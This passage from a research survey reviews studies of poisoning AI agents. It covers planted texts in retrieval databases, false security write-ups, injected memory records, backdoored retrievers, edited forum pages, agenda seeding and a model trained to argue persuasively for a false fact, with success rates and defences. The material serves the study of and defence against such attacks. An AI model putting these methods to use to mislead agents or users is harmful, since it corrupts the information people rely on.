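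They then added more passages with correct answers to each database, at a medium and a large scale. On NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% at the medium scale and 3% at the large scale. On MS-MARCO, it fell from 81% to 30% and 8%, respectively. For most NQ questions, the original database had supplied only one correct passage among the top five, so the planted texts had few correct passages to compete with.

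Part of the drop came from fewer planted texts reaching the top five. The benchmark measures this with an F1 score, which combines the share of retrieved texts that are planted with the share of planted texts that are retrieved. With the medium expansion, the score halved from 0.96 to 0.48, while the attack's success rate fell by more than four fifths. In many cases, therefore, the model must have received false texts without giving the false answer.

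*PoisonedRAG* and the attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) differ in how much they depend on the number of false texts. The later paper argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the false texts outnumber the retrieved texts that contain the correct answer. The 48% success rate on NQ with one false text among five may be consistent with this claim, because the other four passages were clean but many of them may not have contained the answer.

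The paper's own attack, CorruptRAG, aims to make each planted text more effective. In the benchmark, its stronger variant succeeded on 88% of the original NQ questions, 50% after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one. On MS-MARCO, it still succeeded on 44% after the large expansion. An attacker may therefore gain more from making one text more convincing than from planting more texts, at the same stage or another.

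The seven defences varied widely in how well they stopped PoisonedRAG on the original NQ questions. Two filters that look for statistically unusual texts left the attack's success rate at 60% or 61%. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model uses its sources, cut it to 5%, with 68% of answers correct. Zhang and colleagues still describe the protection as partial. Attacks that only try to make the system refuse to answer were generally easier to stop than attacks that try to make it give a particular false answer.

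These results are encouraging for well-covered subjects. A small valve maker is a harder case because there may be no second source on its deliveries.

### When nothing contradicts the false source

In *Poisoned Playbooks*, Park, Choi and Nam (2026) studied agents that look for weaknesses in software, a subject where information is often scarce. The agents consult public write-ups by security researchers. The attacker publishes one write-up with a false technical claim, for example that a protection prevents a real weakness from being exploited. An agent that believes this claim may abandon the correct approach or spend its time on one that can't work.

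Park and colleagues compared two settings. In the direct setting, they gave the agent the false write-up along with the task's source files, which it could use to check the write-up. In the full pipeline, they added the write-up to a copy of a database containing 8,651 others, and the agent had to find it and then work on the task with its usual tools. This tested searching more realistically, but they also removed correct write-ups on the same subject where necessary, which left the attacker with unusually little competition.

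An agent counted as adopting a false claim when its strategy depended on a claim found only in the false write-up. In the direct setting, with 11 hacking exercises, agents rejected some claims, an older Claude model accepted others that a newer one rejected, and both models accepted the rest. When no competing source was available, agents adopted the false claim in every case tested (5 with Claude, 9 with GPT-5.3 and 9 with Gemini).

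In the successful pipeline attacks, the false write-up appeared at or near the top of the search results. When an attack failed, the agent had often read the write-up and rejected it. In one exercise, the agent rejected a false claim about a database after seeing code that contradicted it. In another, it accepted a false claim about how an outside software library reads network addresses, because the task files contained nothing to check the claim against. Park and colleagues report the pipeline results as individual cases, so there is no overall pipeline success rate to compare with the direct one.

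Their explanation depends on what the agent can use to refute a claim. The agent can check some claims against the files it has, some only against what the model learned in training, and some against neither. They tested this on 11 real software vulnerabilities. The newer Claude model rejected the false claims about three famous ones, but accepted them for seven of the eight that became public after its training data ended. It rejected the false claim about the eighth because it already knew enough about the component involved.

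The general pattern is plausible, but the classification explains less than it seems to. Park and colleagues assigned the levels partly by looking at which claims the agents adopted, so the levels would be expected to match adoption. In one test, the agent rejected the database claim by reading the code, but in another, they class the same claim as one that the local files can't settle. They used one agent design throughout.

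Park and colleagues also cut adoption in five exercises from 100% to zero or nearly zero by telling the agent to separate claims it could verify from claims it could not. The agent then went back to a strategy based on the source files. The instruction helped because those files were available. For the valve maker's delivery record, the equivalent would be shipping data or a customer's phone number, and without either the agents could only mark the claim as unverified.

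### False records in memory

As in Ahn and Chang's test, an attack on memory has to get a false record stored, retrieved and followed.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, skipped the first step by assuming that the attacker can add records directly. Each false record contains a trigger, which is a short string of words, and an example of the behaviour the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the trigger so that any request containing it has an embedding close to those of the false records and far from those of ordinary requests. The agent then retrieves the false records when a request contains the trigger, and almost never otherwise. Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent with 20 false records among about 23,000, a question-answering agent with 4 among 10,000 passages, and a healthcare agent with 2 among about 700.

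*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no direct access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps all users' records in one shared memory, and sends requests that lead the agent to confuse one patient, medicine or product with another. The agent writes out the false reasoning itself, stores it, and later retrieves it when another user makes a request. Over several rounds, the attacker gradually removes the misleading part of the requests until the stored ones look ordinary. In most tests, 15 such requests arrived in random order among 50 unrelated ones from other users.

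| Average rate | AgentPoison | MINJA |
|---|---|---|
| Injection: the false record gets into memory | assumed | 98.2% |
| Retrieval: the system brings it back | 81.2% | not reported separately |
| Use: the agent takes the intended action after retrieval | 59.4% | not reported separately |
| End-to-end success | 62.6% | 76.8% |

The abstract of *AgentPoison* gives an average attack success rate above 80%, but only the retrieval rate is that high. The end-to-end rate in the last row is 62.6%, although the retrieval and use rates multiply to about 48%. It is higher because it counts the final effect on the agent's surroundings (a collision, for the driving agent), which can occur without the intended action. In one healthcare test with Llama 3, the agent took the intended action in 7.7% of cases after retrieval, yet the harmful effect occurred in 68.9% of all cases. With no attack, that agent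 acted correctly only 32.8% of the time. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the same effects occurred without an attack, so some of the successes may be ordinary agent errors.

MINJA omits a different measurement, the retrieval rate. In its experiments, 98.2% of attack requests produced a false record, but only 76.8% of later requests followed one. Without the retrieval rate, readers cannot tell whether the system failed to find the records or the agent read them and ignored them. The 76.8% is an average of results that ranged from 57.0% for swapping patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for swapping products in an online shop.

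Honest records weakened MINJA in that same hospital database, where success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of unrelated requests rose from 25 to 100. Success stayed above 80% in a second hospital database and in the shop. Dong and colleagues started with nearly empty memories, which probably helped the attacker. Chen and colleagues had found that the healthcare agent, with its original four stored examples, was vulnerable to almost every attack they tried, so they added 700 records to make their own test harder.

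MINJA is persistent, since the attacker sends many requests over time. But it is still single-point poisoning, because all the requests come in through the same entry point and work by getting false records written back. The manufacturer would be exposed to this attack if suppliers could use the same purchasing assistant as its own staff, because the valve maker could then plant its false delivery record just by asking questions.

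### Attacks in more than one place

AgentPoison puts the attacker's content in two places: false records in memory and a trigger in a user's request. Without the trigger, the records lowered the agents' accuracy by an average of only 0.74%. The combination is therefore far more effective than two independent attempts would be, but only because the records and the trigger are designed to work together. The trigger contains no claim about the world and gives the agent no reason to believe the records. A lying analyst who vouches for a false web page would instead have to make the page more credible.

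Dong and colleagues ran one attack after another on the same memory. The second attack succeeded less often than it did on a clean memory, with its success rate falling from 50.0% to 30.0% in one hospital database and from 86.7% to 70.0% in the other. Each rate is based on only 30 requests, so the drops amount to six requests and five. The two attacks also had different aims, and two attacks with the same aim might have helped each other. Still, the result suggests that more poisoning does not always do more harm. *FORGE* reports possible similar interference when five planted documents, all entering at retrieval, competed for one research agent's attention.

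*BackdoorAgent* (2026) comes closer to following an attack through a whole workflow. It is a framework for testing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours activated by a trigger, with separate insertion points in planning, memory and tool use. It records the agent's plans, retrieved memories and tool results, so researchers can see whether a trigger planted in one component reappears in later steps.

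However, the framework models each attack as a change to a single component, whose effects spread as the agent reuses the altered output. Similarly, *MemoryDojo* lets the attacker alter a tool result but not later ones, and the agent's memory carries the poison forward. Both designs can measure how far the poison spreads, but neither requires the attacker to intervene again at another stage.

Backdoor results are also indirect evidence about false knowledge. A trigger can survive from one step to the next, or set off an action, without the agent coming to believe anything. False knowledge has to survive comparison with other evidence, and the results from the expanded databases show how badly it can do in that comparison. The manufacturer therefore couldn't infer from a high persistence rate for triggers how long a false delivery record would last once an agent had read three complaints in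 the trade press.

Attacks that combine several methods in one task also give the attacker more attempts, so a higher success rate alone doesn't show that the methods strengthen each other. The fair comparison is with the success rate expected from independent attempts, not with that of the best single method.

None of these experiments varied the number of stages while holding the total amount of false content fixed. Zou and colleagues varied the number of false texts, but only at retrieval. Dong and colleagues varied the number of honest records alongside the false ones. Chen and colleagues compared different triggers and different numbers of false records, but always divided the attack between memory and request in the same way.

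Such a test would need a way to compare amounts across stages. Counting texts or words isn't enough, because an agent may read a web page once but see a memory record again in every similar task. An experimenter could instead match how often the false claim appears in the agents' inputs, or how much work the attacker has to do. Park and colleagues took 30 to 60 minutes to produce each false write-up. At that rate, an attacker with three hours could produce three to six write-ups for retrieval, or produce fewer and use the remaining time to get the false claim into the discussion and the memory.

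## Experiments on research agents

A research agent searches many times for one report, and what it reads in one search influences what it looks for in the next. According to Luo and colleagues, further searches dilute the influence of a single false page by bringing in other sources, but they can also bring in more of the attacker's material if the page changes the agent's plan. The experiments differ mainly in which of these effects the attacker can exploit.

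### How reading shapes the next search

The agent first splits the user's question into sub-questions and writes a search query for each. A search engine returns a ranked list of titles and short summaries (snippets), and the agent opens the pages that look useful. It takes notes, compares the sources, and decides whether to follow up a lead, try another angle, look further into one source, or stop. Then it writes the report.

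*Bridge Evidence* (2026), a study of search agents with no attacker, writes the link between reading and searching as

((thought + CW)ₜ, Dₜ[:10]) → qₜ₊₁.

Here (thought + CW)ₜ is the agent's reasoning at step t plus everything in its context window, the text that the model can see. Dₜ[:10] is the ten top-ranked paragraphs from the latest search, and qₜ₊₁ is the next query. The agent in the study answered questions by searching Wikipedia, with at most four searches per question. A paragraph that doesn't help answer the question directly may still supply the term that makes the next query work. In the supplier case, an article that never mentions deliveries might give the valve maker's former name, and a search for that name might find years of complaints.

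An attacker can exploit the same link by planting a page that gives the agent something new to look up. How far the agent pursues it depends on its search habits. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) analysed more than 14 million real search requests from agents and classified how each query differed from the one before. In sessions that called for reasoning, about 48% of the moves were to a new part of the problem, which should bring in new sources. But the agents also seemed to refine a search more readily than reconsider it, so a misleading early page could keep them searching in the wrong area for a while.

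### One unreliable site

*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest attack, one unreliable website among real search results. A language model generated a site for each of 300 test cases, which covered five kinds of risk, including misinformation and prompt injection. The experimenters inserted the site directly into the results, so every agent saw the same evidence. According to Paper Notes' *SafeSearch*, a summary of the study, they did this only in the first round of searching, and the generated content dated from after the models' training cutoff. The models therefore knew little that could contradict it.

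The highest attack success rate (ASR) was 90.5%. According to the copy of the abstract on OpenTrain, a site that catalogues AI papers, this was for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in one of three agent designs. The study tested 17 models, so this worst result shows little about how a typical model performed. Luo and colleagues report that misinformation was most dangerous when it was hard to verify, which matches what Park and colleagues found with false write-ups about software. Reminding the agents to be careful about unreliable sources gave only limited protection.

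Success rates were much lower in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), although its attacker had better access. The study assumes that at least one of the attacker's pages appears for the main query and for every related follow-up the agent is likely to make. It counts an attack as successful when the agent endorses the attacker's claim in its answer. According to OpenTrain's copy of the abstract, success rates over 308 cases per model ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

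The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the gap between 90.5% and 31.4% can't be attributed to one cause. The zero result still shows that at least one model could encounter planted pages throughout its relevant searches and never endorse their claims, so appearing on every page of results doesn't guarantee that a model will believe the attacker.

### Thirteen words on a popular page

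An attacker can add text to a page that already ranks well in search results, rather than publish a new page and hope it does. Forums and question-and-answer sites let almost anyone do this. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) describes a version of this attack called WARP. The attacker looks for pages that often appear in searches on a topic, then adds a short passage promoting a chosen product or organisation.

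Luo and colleagues tested three open-source research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. They intercepted web pages on their way to the agent and edited them there, without altering any real website. They report that a single edit of about 13 words reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, and that the final report cited the edited page in 38% to 51%.

In the threat model, the attacker doesn't know users' questions, but the test gave the attacker some help. An agent rewrites the user's question into several queries, so it may find different pages from those the attacker finds by searching the topic directly. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov therefore observed the agents' own searches and chose target pages from the results. A real attacker would have to guess those pages and would probably sometimes guess wrong.

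A report can also cite a manipulated page without changing its conclusion. It might cite the edited forum page for an unrelated fact, or mention the promoted product but recommend another. WARP's figures show that one small edit can get through retrieval and into the sources of a finished report, which is already worrying for anyone who trusts the reference list, but they don't measure what share of users would have received the wrong recommendation.

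The attacker can also spread the added text over several pages or a whole online community. An agent could defend against this by ignoring user-generated content, but it would then lose much of what real customers say about a product. For a small valve maker, customer forums may be the only independent source on late deliveries.

### One false entry in every search

Of these attacks, breadcrumbing most resembles the repeated injection in the averaging models. Luo and colleagues report that agents that follow up and cross-check often dilute the influence of a single planted page, but that planting one coordinated entry per query raises the success rate significantly. They conclude that studies should measure an attacker's power over such agents by the number of entries per round of searching rather than the total number.

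The number of false entries per round matters when an agent responds to doubt by searching again. Suppose each search returns five results and the agent searches ten times. A single planted page makes up 1 of the 50 results, or 2%, and its share shrinks with each further search. One planted entry per search makes up 10 of the 50, or 20%, and that share stays the same however many times the agent searches.

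The stronger attack also uses more false content, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. An experimenter could isolate it by putting ten entries into the first search in one condition and one entry into each of ten searches in another. A third condition, with one unrelated entry per search, would show how much the coordination adds.

Breadcrumbing requires unusual access, because the attacker has to control a place in the search results, for instance through advertising slots, a compromised search proxy or a malicious search tool. The valve maker could quickly put up a website, but could not easily get its content into the results of every search the manufacturer's agents make.

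In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker gains similar reach by altering the retriever, the component that ranks documents for the agent. The altered retriever works normally until a question contains a trigger. In a few selected examples, the agent answered the clean question correctly after one or two rounds of retrieval, but with the trigger it used five rounds, reached its search limit and gave no answer. These examples don't show how often this happens. In another version of the attack, the altered retriever favours a chosen document across rounds. Tampering with the retriever once is enough to affect every later search, so this attacker doesn't have to intervene in the workflow again.

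### Pages that vouch for one another

Searching for more sources helps only if some of them are independent of the attacker. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens as planted pages look more independent. Its benchmark, HAE-GEO, contains 72,039 clean pages and three sets of 770 poisoned pages each. An agent faces one poisoned set at a time, so about 1% of the pages in each condition are poisoned.

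The simplest set consists mostly of direct promotional claims on isolated pages. The higher levels surround these claims with ordinary-looking context and signs of credibility, such as ratings, certifications, test reports and user feedback. They also increasingly use pages that cite one another to provide false corroboration. Every level has the same number of poisoned pages, so the amount published can't explain a difference between levels.

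Bi and colleagues also recorded exactly what each agent saw. A poisoned page may never come up in a search, or it may appear in the results without showing the relevant claim. Counting these cases as resistance would make an agent with a poor search engine seem more sceptical than it is.

The ten agents tested were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported one another. Adaptive searching improved the agents' final resistance but not their recognition of bad evidence or the usefulness of their answers. Luo and colleagues report that prompts telling the agents to be careful made them verify more, but this rarely led them to correct a claim they had already accepted.

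The reviewer in the supplier case would make this mistake if its search for confirmation turned up another planted page. It needs a source that the valve maker could not have written or influenced, such as the manufacturer's own delivery log.

These results don't necessarily conflict with *PoisonedRAG*, where agreeing texts did no better than separate attempts would have. HAE-GEO measures recognition as well as the final answer, and its fake support is more elaborate than several texts making the same assertion. Its higher levels also add camouflage and signs of authority as well as corroboration, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall in recognition comes from pages agreeing with each other.

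Luo and colleagues describe an attack called Lazy Grounding, which misleads search agents with true but distracting evidence. It lowered the agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average, a fairly modest loss. A detector that looks for false statements would not flag these pages. The attacker resembles a propagandist who passes on real but unrepresentative results.

### Redirecting later searches

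The attacks so far mostly put false content where the agent was already going to look, while *FORGE* tries to change where it looks. An early poisoned document can lead the agent to add a sub-question, the search for an answer can retrieve more poisoned evidence, and the final report can combine all of it. Counting each attack as a success or failure doesn't capture the effect well, because a long report may be wrong about one sub-question and right about the others.

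The defence in *FORGE* is root-query anchoring, which keeps follow-up queries close in meaning to the user's original question. In a test on 10 queries, it reduced the infection rate from 38.5% to 18.3%, but with so few queries, the result might be quite different on another ten. Luo and colleagues class the infection rate as a measure of the research process. It tracks contamination through the agent's work, so halving it doesn't necessarily halve the number of wrong conclusions.

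Another, more basic problem with anchoring is that good research often moves away from the original question. If the manufacturer asks about late deliveries, a useful agent might look into the valve maker's foundry, then a strike at the foundry's port. A strict anchor could block those searches but allow a planted page about "delivery reliability", which sounds closer to the user's question.

*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assigns planted documents different roles. A bait document addresses the agent's current line of reasoning and leads it to search for an obscure subject. Link documents keep it on that path, and a final document supplies the attacker's content. Only the attacker's documents cover the obscure subject, so they don't compete with legitimate sources when the agent searches for it. The final document doesn't have to match the user's question, because one of the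 agent's intermediate queries will retrieve it.

The attacker needs to know a lot about the target system. The link and final documents work for many questions, but the attacker generates the bait separately for each reasoning step observed in the system. Choi and colleagues call the setting black-box because the attacker can't inspect the system's internal workings, but someone who publishes web pages and never sees the agent's reasoning would find the bait much harder to write.

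*EcoGEO* (2026) describes a related commercial attack, in which a set of pages promotes a product. An entry page that resembles a buying guide attracts the agent and directs it to supporting pages, which refer to one another. The entry page serves to make the supporting pages easy to find, so it doesn't need to persuade the agent that the product is good. As in KidnapRAG, the attacker plans a path through several research steps but still supplies all the material through retrieval.

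### Changing what counts as good

Suppose the manufacturer's planner has settled on its three questions about solvency, delivery and safety certificates, and the valve maker does badly on delivery. The valve maker could persuade the planner to ask a fourth question, for which it has already prepared the answer, instead of lying about its deliveries.

Luo and colleagues call this agenda seeding and tested it in 3,520 runs. They chose 20 categories of consumer product, such as robot vacuums and portable power stations, and invented five brands for each. In each category, one product was best on three of four ordinary criteria, and the attacker promoted the product that ranked third. Because the brands didn't exist, the models couldn't rely on knowledge from training.

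Each product category had 18 honest pages in the full collection and 6 in a smaller one, used to represent a subject that few people write about. The agent started with three queries and searched in three rounds, reading the results and proposing two or three new queries each time. It then wrote a short report ranking the products. Without an attack, it always ranked the best product first.

Luo and colleagues compared three attacks, each using three new pages on different websites. The first promoted the attacker's product. The second used the same pages with an added instruction to the AI. In the third, agenda seeding, an ordinary-looking buying guide introduced an invented performance measure and described it as important, without naming the attacker's product. The other two pages discussed the measure and reported that the product did very well on it. The table gives the share of reports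 that ranked each product first, based on 100 runs per figure.

| Attack | Attacker's product, full collection | Attacker's product, thin collection | Best product, full collection | Best product, thin collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Promotion | 0% | 6% | 98% | 93% |
| Promotion with an instruction | 5% | 1% | 94% | 98% |
| Agenda seeding | 16% | 28% | 80% | 64% |

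The agent read the attacker's promotional pages in every run and cited them in at least 98% of runs, but it almost never adopted their recommendation, and nearly every report reached the right conclusion. Most of the other sources contradicted the attacker's pages. Studies that use citation as their main measure could therefore overstate how much an attack changes a report's conclusions.

Agenda seeding avoided that contradiction because no honest page mentioned the invented measure. At least 96% of the reports mentioned it, although it didn't decide the ranking in most of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the measure in every report but ranked the attacker's product first in only 2.5% of runs with the full collection and 7.5% with the thin one. Qwen3.8-Flash ranked the product first in 22.5% of runs with the full collection and 47.5% with the thin one, and Kimi-K3 did so in 30% with either.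 The models resisted ordinary promotion about equally well, so resisting advertisements evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can question a criterion.

Follow-up searches may not fully explain this success, because the agent often found the pages about the invented measure before making any. With the thin collection, it found them in the first round in 82% of runs. It looked up the measure in a follow-up search in 72% of runs with the full collection and 88% with the thin one.

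Luo and colleagues tested how planning affects the attack by limiting the agent to one round. With the full collection and two of the models, the attack's success rate fell from 12.5% to 6.2%, or from ten runs in 80 to five. They also removed the buying guide, and success fell from 12.5% to 10.0% with the full collection and from 27.5% to 18.8% with the thin one. Most of these differences are too small to rule out chance. Multi-round planning probably helps the attacker, but the invented criterion can do damage once it is among the evidence.

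### Four defences against a false criterion

The same experiment compared four defences. Each figure in the next table is based on 160 runs, pooled across Qwen and DeepSeek and across both collections.

| Defence | Best product first, no attack | Attacker's product first, agenda seeding | Best product first, agenda seeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
| Detecting instructions | 100% | 20.0% | 73.1% |
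| Root-query anchoring | 100% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking the agent to verify | 86.2% | 8.8% | 66.2% |
| Provenance tagging | 100% | 15.0% | 78.1% |

The instruction detector removed every page that contained instructions to the AI, but it could not detect agenda seeding, which contains none. The detector also increased the amount of text the models processed by about 69%.

Anchoring reduced the share of runs in which the agent looked up the invented measure from 75.6% to 54.4%, but it did not reduce the share that chose the attacker's product. Queries about the measure were somewhat less similar to the original question than ordinary follow-ups were, but the two groups overlapped. The threshold blocked 39.2% of the queries about the measure and 9.1% of normal ones. Blocking later searches came too late when the measure had already appeared in the first round. A defence can therefore improve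 the research path without improving the conclusion, which is a reason for caution about the fall in infection in *FORGE*.

Asking the agent to cross-check sources and distrust isolated claims cut the attack's success rate by more than half. However, the agent also chose the best product less often, with or without an attack. It made no top choice in 22.5% of the attacked runs and 12.5% of the clean ones, and much of the protection came from answering fewer questions. A manufacturer might accept a missing answer for a two-year contract, where a person can follow up.

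Luo and colleagues designed provenance tagging to avoid this loss. When a follow-up search depends on a named concept that only one website has mentioned, the system labels the search and the pages first found through it. The agent must not let a criterion or claim supported only by those pages decide its conclusion. The reasoning is sound, since a search for an invented measure will return pages about that measure, and these aren't independent evidence that it matters.

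The tagging prevented 8 of the 32 successful attacks and caused no new ones. It did not harm the clean runs, which makes it the more usable of the two defences that worked. But the tags appeared in only 21.2% of the attacked runs, partly because the agent often found the relevant pages without a follow-up search. An attacker who adapted to the defence weakened it further, and its remaining benefit could have been due to chance.

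The sandbox was small. One model wrote all the honest pages, the search engine ranked pages by matching keywords, and the attacker supplied three pages against as few as six honest ones on the same product category. Luo and colleagues present the results as evidence that the attack is feasible, not as success rates for commercial systems. The comparison between attacks is stronger evidence than the absolute figures. Every attack used the same number of pages, so the differences in results came from what the pages were designed to do rather than how many there were. The comparison doesn't test whether the attacker would do better by using several stages of the workflow.

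### Three routes between stages

Luo and colleagues identify three ways poison can spread through research work. The shortest path runs from retrieval back to planning, as when a false page leads the agent to search for more of the attacker's material. *FORGE* and *KidnapRAG* depend on this feedback. Agenda seeding benefits from it but still partly works without it, so an attack can sometimes influence the conclusion without influencing planning.

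A false claim can also gain influence after the agent weighs the evidence and before it finishes the report. Once the agent accepts the claim, it may repeat it in several sections and attach citations to it. In WARP, more runs retrieved the edited page than cited it, which suggests some filtering at this point. The false claims that remain seem more credible because of the correct statements around them. A reader who checks three of fifty citations will probably check three good ones, and even a citation check can only confirm that the source contains the claim, not that the claim is true.

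Finally, the report can carry the error beyond the original task. Another agent may read the report directly, or the owner may publish it on the web, where later searches can find it. In the supplier case, write-back to shared memory makes this route much shorter. The experiments on research agents provide little evidence for this route. Most end when the agent finishes its report, so they can't show whether the next agent would repeat the error or discover it.

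None of these attacks on research agents is full-process poisoning, because the attacker injects at only one stage. Breadcrumbing injects repeatedly through one channel, while KidnapRAG and agenda seeding use several documents prepared for different points in the research but deliver them all through search.

### What the coded studies cover

Luo and colleagues coded 34 studies dating from January 2023 to September 2026, 19 of which first appeared in 2026. Only five involve three or more of the four stages in their scheme. That number overstates the evidence on full-process poisoning, because the coding records where an attack has influence or a defence operates, not where an attacker repeatedly adds content. WARP counts as a three-stage study although its basic attack is one edit, and two of the other four are defences.

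Most of the studies assume an attacker who publishes new pages. Three consider edits to existing pages, and two consider control over entries in search results. None considers an attacker who controls part of the supply chain, such as a search service, a tool server or one of the agents in the team. The coding isn't a complete census of the field, because the 34 studies don't include *EcoGEO* or *Backdoor in the Loop*, which addresses a closely related threat.

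Success rates are hard to compare even within this group, because the studies use more than ten incompatible measures, including citation, endorsement and infection rates. Fourteen studies evaluated a defence, but almost none tested it against an attacker who knew how it worked and adapted to it.

None of the 34 studies poisoned a commercial product end to end. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov examined only which pages the OpenAI and Google products retrieved and cited. There are good ethical reasons to stop there, since a page planted on the live web could mislead real users. Luo and colleagues suggest working with vendors to test controlled copies of their systems. Such a test could use a company's real search and safety measures while keeping the false pages away from its customers.

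## Experiments on discussion among agents

An attacker who controls one agent in a team can state the false claim in a message that the other agents read as part of their work, without having to get a page into anyone's search results. In the experiments, this usually changes some of the benign agents' answers. The number depends on how the controlled agent presents the claim, its position in the team, and probably what the other agents already know.

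### From one claim to apparent agreement

Suppose the analyst, who is the insider, tells the team that the valve maker delivers 98% of its orders on time. The planner includes the figure in a summary of the discussion. The reviewer then reads the figure in messages from two colleagues and may take this as two separate opinions. In the next round, the analyst can cite the planner's summary as support.

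This resembles false corroboration, except that the attacker planted only one of the messages and a benign agent supplied the other. The claim also changes as agents restate it. The planner might write that delivery is not a concern, and the reviewer might then drop delivery from the checklist. The latest messages then no longer contain the 98% figure, but the team still relies on it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output states the claim or if its conclusion would fail without it.

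### An agent trained to hold a false belief

*Flooding Spread of Manipulated Knowledge in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Communities* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who supplies one agent to a shared platform. The platform writes every agent's instructions, so the attacker can't tell the agent to lie and instead changes the model before handing it over.

The attacker starts by making the model more persuasive. The model answers the same questions twice, once with detailed evidence and once briefly, and the attacker then trains it to favour the detailed style, even if it has to invent the evidence. Next, the attacker edits a small part of the model so that it gets a particular fact wrong. In one example, the edited model gives the baseball player Kenny Lofton's sport as football. The changes barely affected the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so a platform that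 relied on such a test would probably not detect them.

The simulated community had five agents with randomly assigned personalities and hobbies. They discussed the fact in a group chat for three rounds, and the edited agent spoke first. Ju and colleagues repeated this for 1,000 false facts from each of two datasets, CounterFact and zsRE, using three small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often the agents gave the false answer.

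| Model and dataset | Edited agent, alone | Edited agent, in the community | Benign agents, in the community | Benign agents, without the persuasion training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, CounterFact | 98.6% | 62.7% | 42.3% | 23.1% |
| Llama 3, CounterFact | 80.6% | 79.5% | 38.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemma, CounterFact | 93.4% | 61.7% | 50.9% | 47.3% |
| Vicuna, zsRE | 90.1% | 53.6% | 43.3% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3, zsRE | 73.0% | 44.0% | 22.2% | 18.6% |
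| Gemma, zsRE | 66.2% | 50.1% | 40.3% | 37.3% |

Without discussion, benign agents gave the false answers at most about 5% of the time, so the edited agent had a large effect. But in five of the six tests, the edited agent itself gave the false answer much less often in the community than alone, presumably because the benign agents kept stating the correct one. The persuasion training made a big difference only for Vicuna.

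A separate test also suggests that the presence of other agents offers some protection. When Ju and colleagues put a false CounterFact claim and invented evidence directly into a benign agent's prompt, the three models accepted it 87% to 97% of the time. In the community, benign agents accepted it 38% to 51% of the time. The two tests also differ in that an edited agent doesn't always state its false belief or argue well for it.

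Some of the apparent belief was also shallow, since the benign agents' rate of false answers fell to between 27% and 32% when the CounterFact questions were reworded. Offensive or harmful falsehoods spread less, at roughly 10% to 18%, which Ju and colleagues attribute to the models' safety training.

With Vicuna, the rate among benign agents fell from 45.8% in a community of two to 28.8% in a community of ten. The averaging model predicts such a fall for a short discussion with one insider. The effect of speaking order was less clear. Speaking last instead of first cut the rate from 50.9% to 21.9% with Gemma, but raised it from 38.4% to 49.5% with Llama 3.

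The attacker edits the model only once, but the edited agent speaks in every round, so false knowledge enters the discussion repeatedly through one entry point. False answers became more common over the rounds. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because the edited agent kept talking or because the benign agents had started to persuade one another. A test in which the edited agent left after one round would distinguish these explanations.

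Ju and colleagues then tested whether the conversations could mislead a benign agent that had not taken part in them. They split each conversation into 15 pieces, one for each agent in each round, and stored the pieces for retrieval. The outside agent answered questions using the pieces that best matched. With ten pieces, it gave the false answer 40% to 51% of the time on CounterFact, close to the rates in the chat itself. On zsRE, it did so 26% to 32% of the time, which was about 12 or 13 percentage points below the chat rates for Vicuna and Gemma but slightly above the chat rate for Llama 3.

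With only one retrieved piece of text, Vicuna's rate on CounterFact was 27.0% instead of 40.5%. Ten pieces can all come from the same conversation, so an agent that retrieves more text may read one insider's claim repeated by several agents. The store held only one conversation about each fact, and the edited agent had taken part in it. The false claim passed through write-back and reuse, but the attacker did nothing at those stages.

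### A model of contagion

Xie and colleagues model a false claim as an infection that spreads through a team. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that it holds the claim in round t. The average over all agents, S(t), is the expected share of the team that holds it. The team has reached a false consensus if S(t) rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds.

The model needs three more quantities. The value aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's messages and 0 if it doesn't. The chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round is β, and the chance that an agent drops the claim is δ. The probability for the next round is then

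sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))[1 − Πⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))].

The first term is the chance that the agent already held the claim and keeps it. The second is the chance that it did not hold the claim and at least one colleague persuades it.

Suppose the reviewer reads messages from the analyst, who certainly holds the claim (s = 1), and from the planner, who holds it with probability 0.5. The reviewer starts at 0.2, with β = 0.4 and δ = 0.1. The chance that neither colleague persuades the reviewer is

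(1 − 0.4 × 1)(1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48,

so the chance that at least one does is 0.52. The reviewer's new probability is

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.52 = 0.18 + 0.416 = 0.596.

If the reviewer read only the analyst's messages, the result would be 0.50. The planner's messages add almost ten points, even if all its information about deliveries came from the analyst.

The expression in square brackets is again the formula for independent attempts, so the model treats a restatement as a fresh attempt to persuade and gives agreement no extra effect. It also has no real place for dissent, because a planner who knows that the claim is false (s = 0) doesn't spread it but can't lower the reviewer's probability either. In the averaging models, a sceptical agent lowers the others' belief in the claim, whereas here all correction comes from δ, which doesn't depend on the quality of the arguments.

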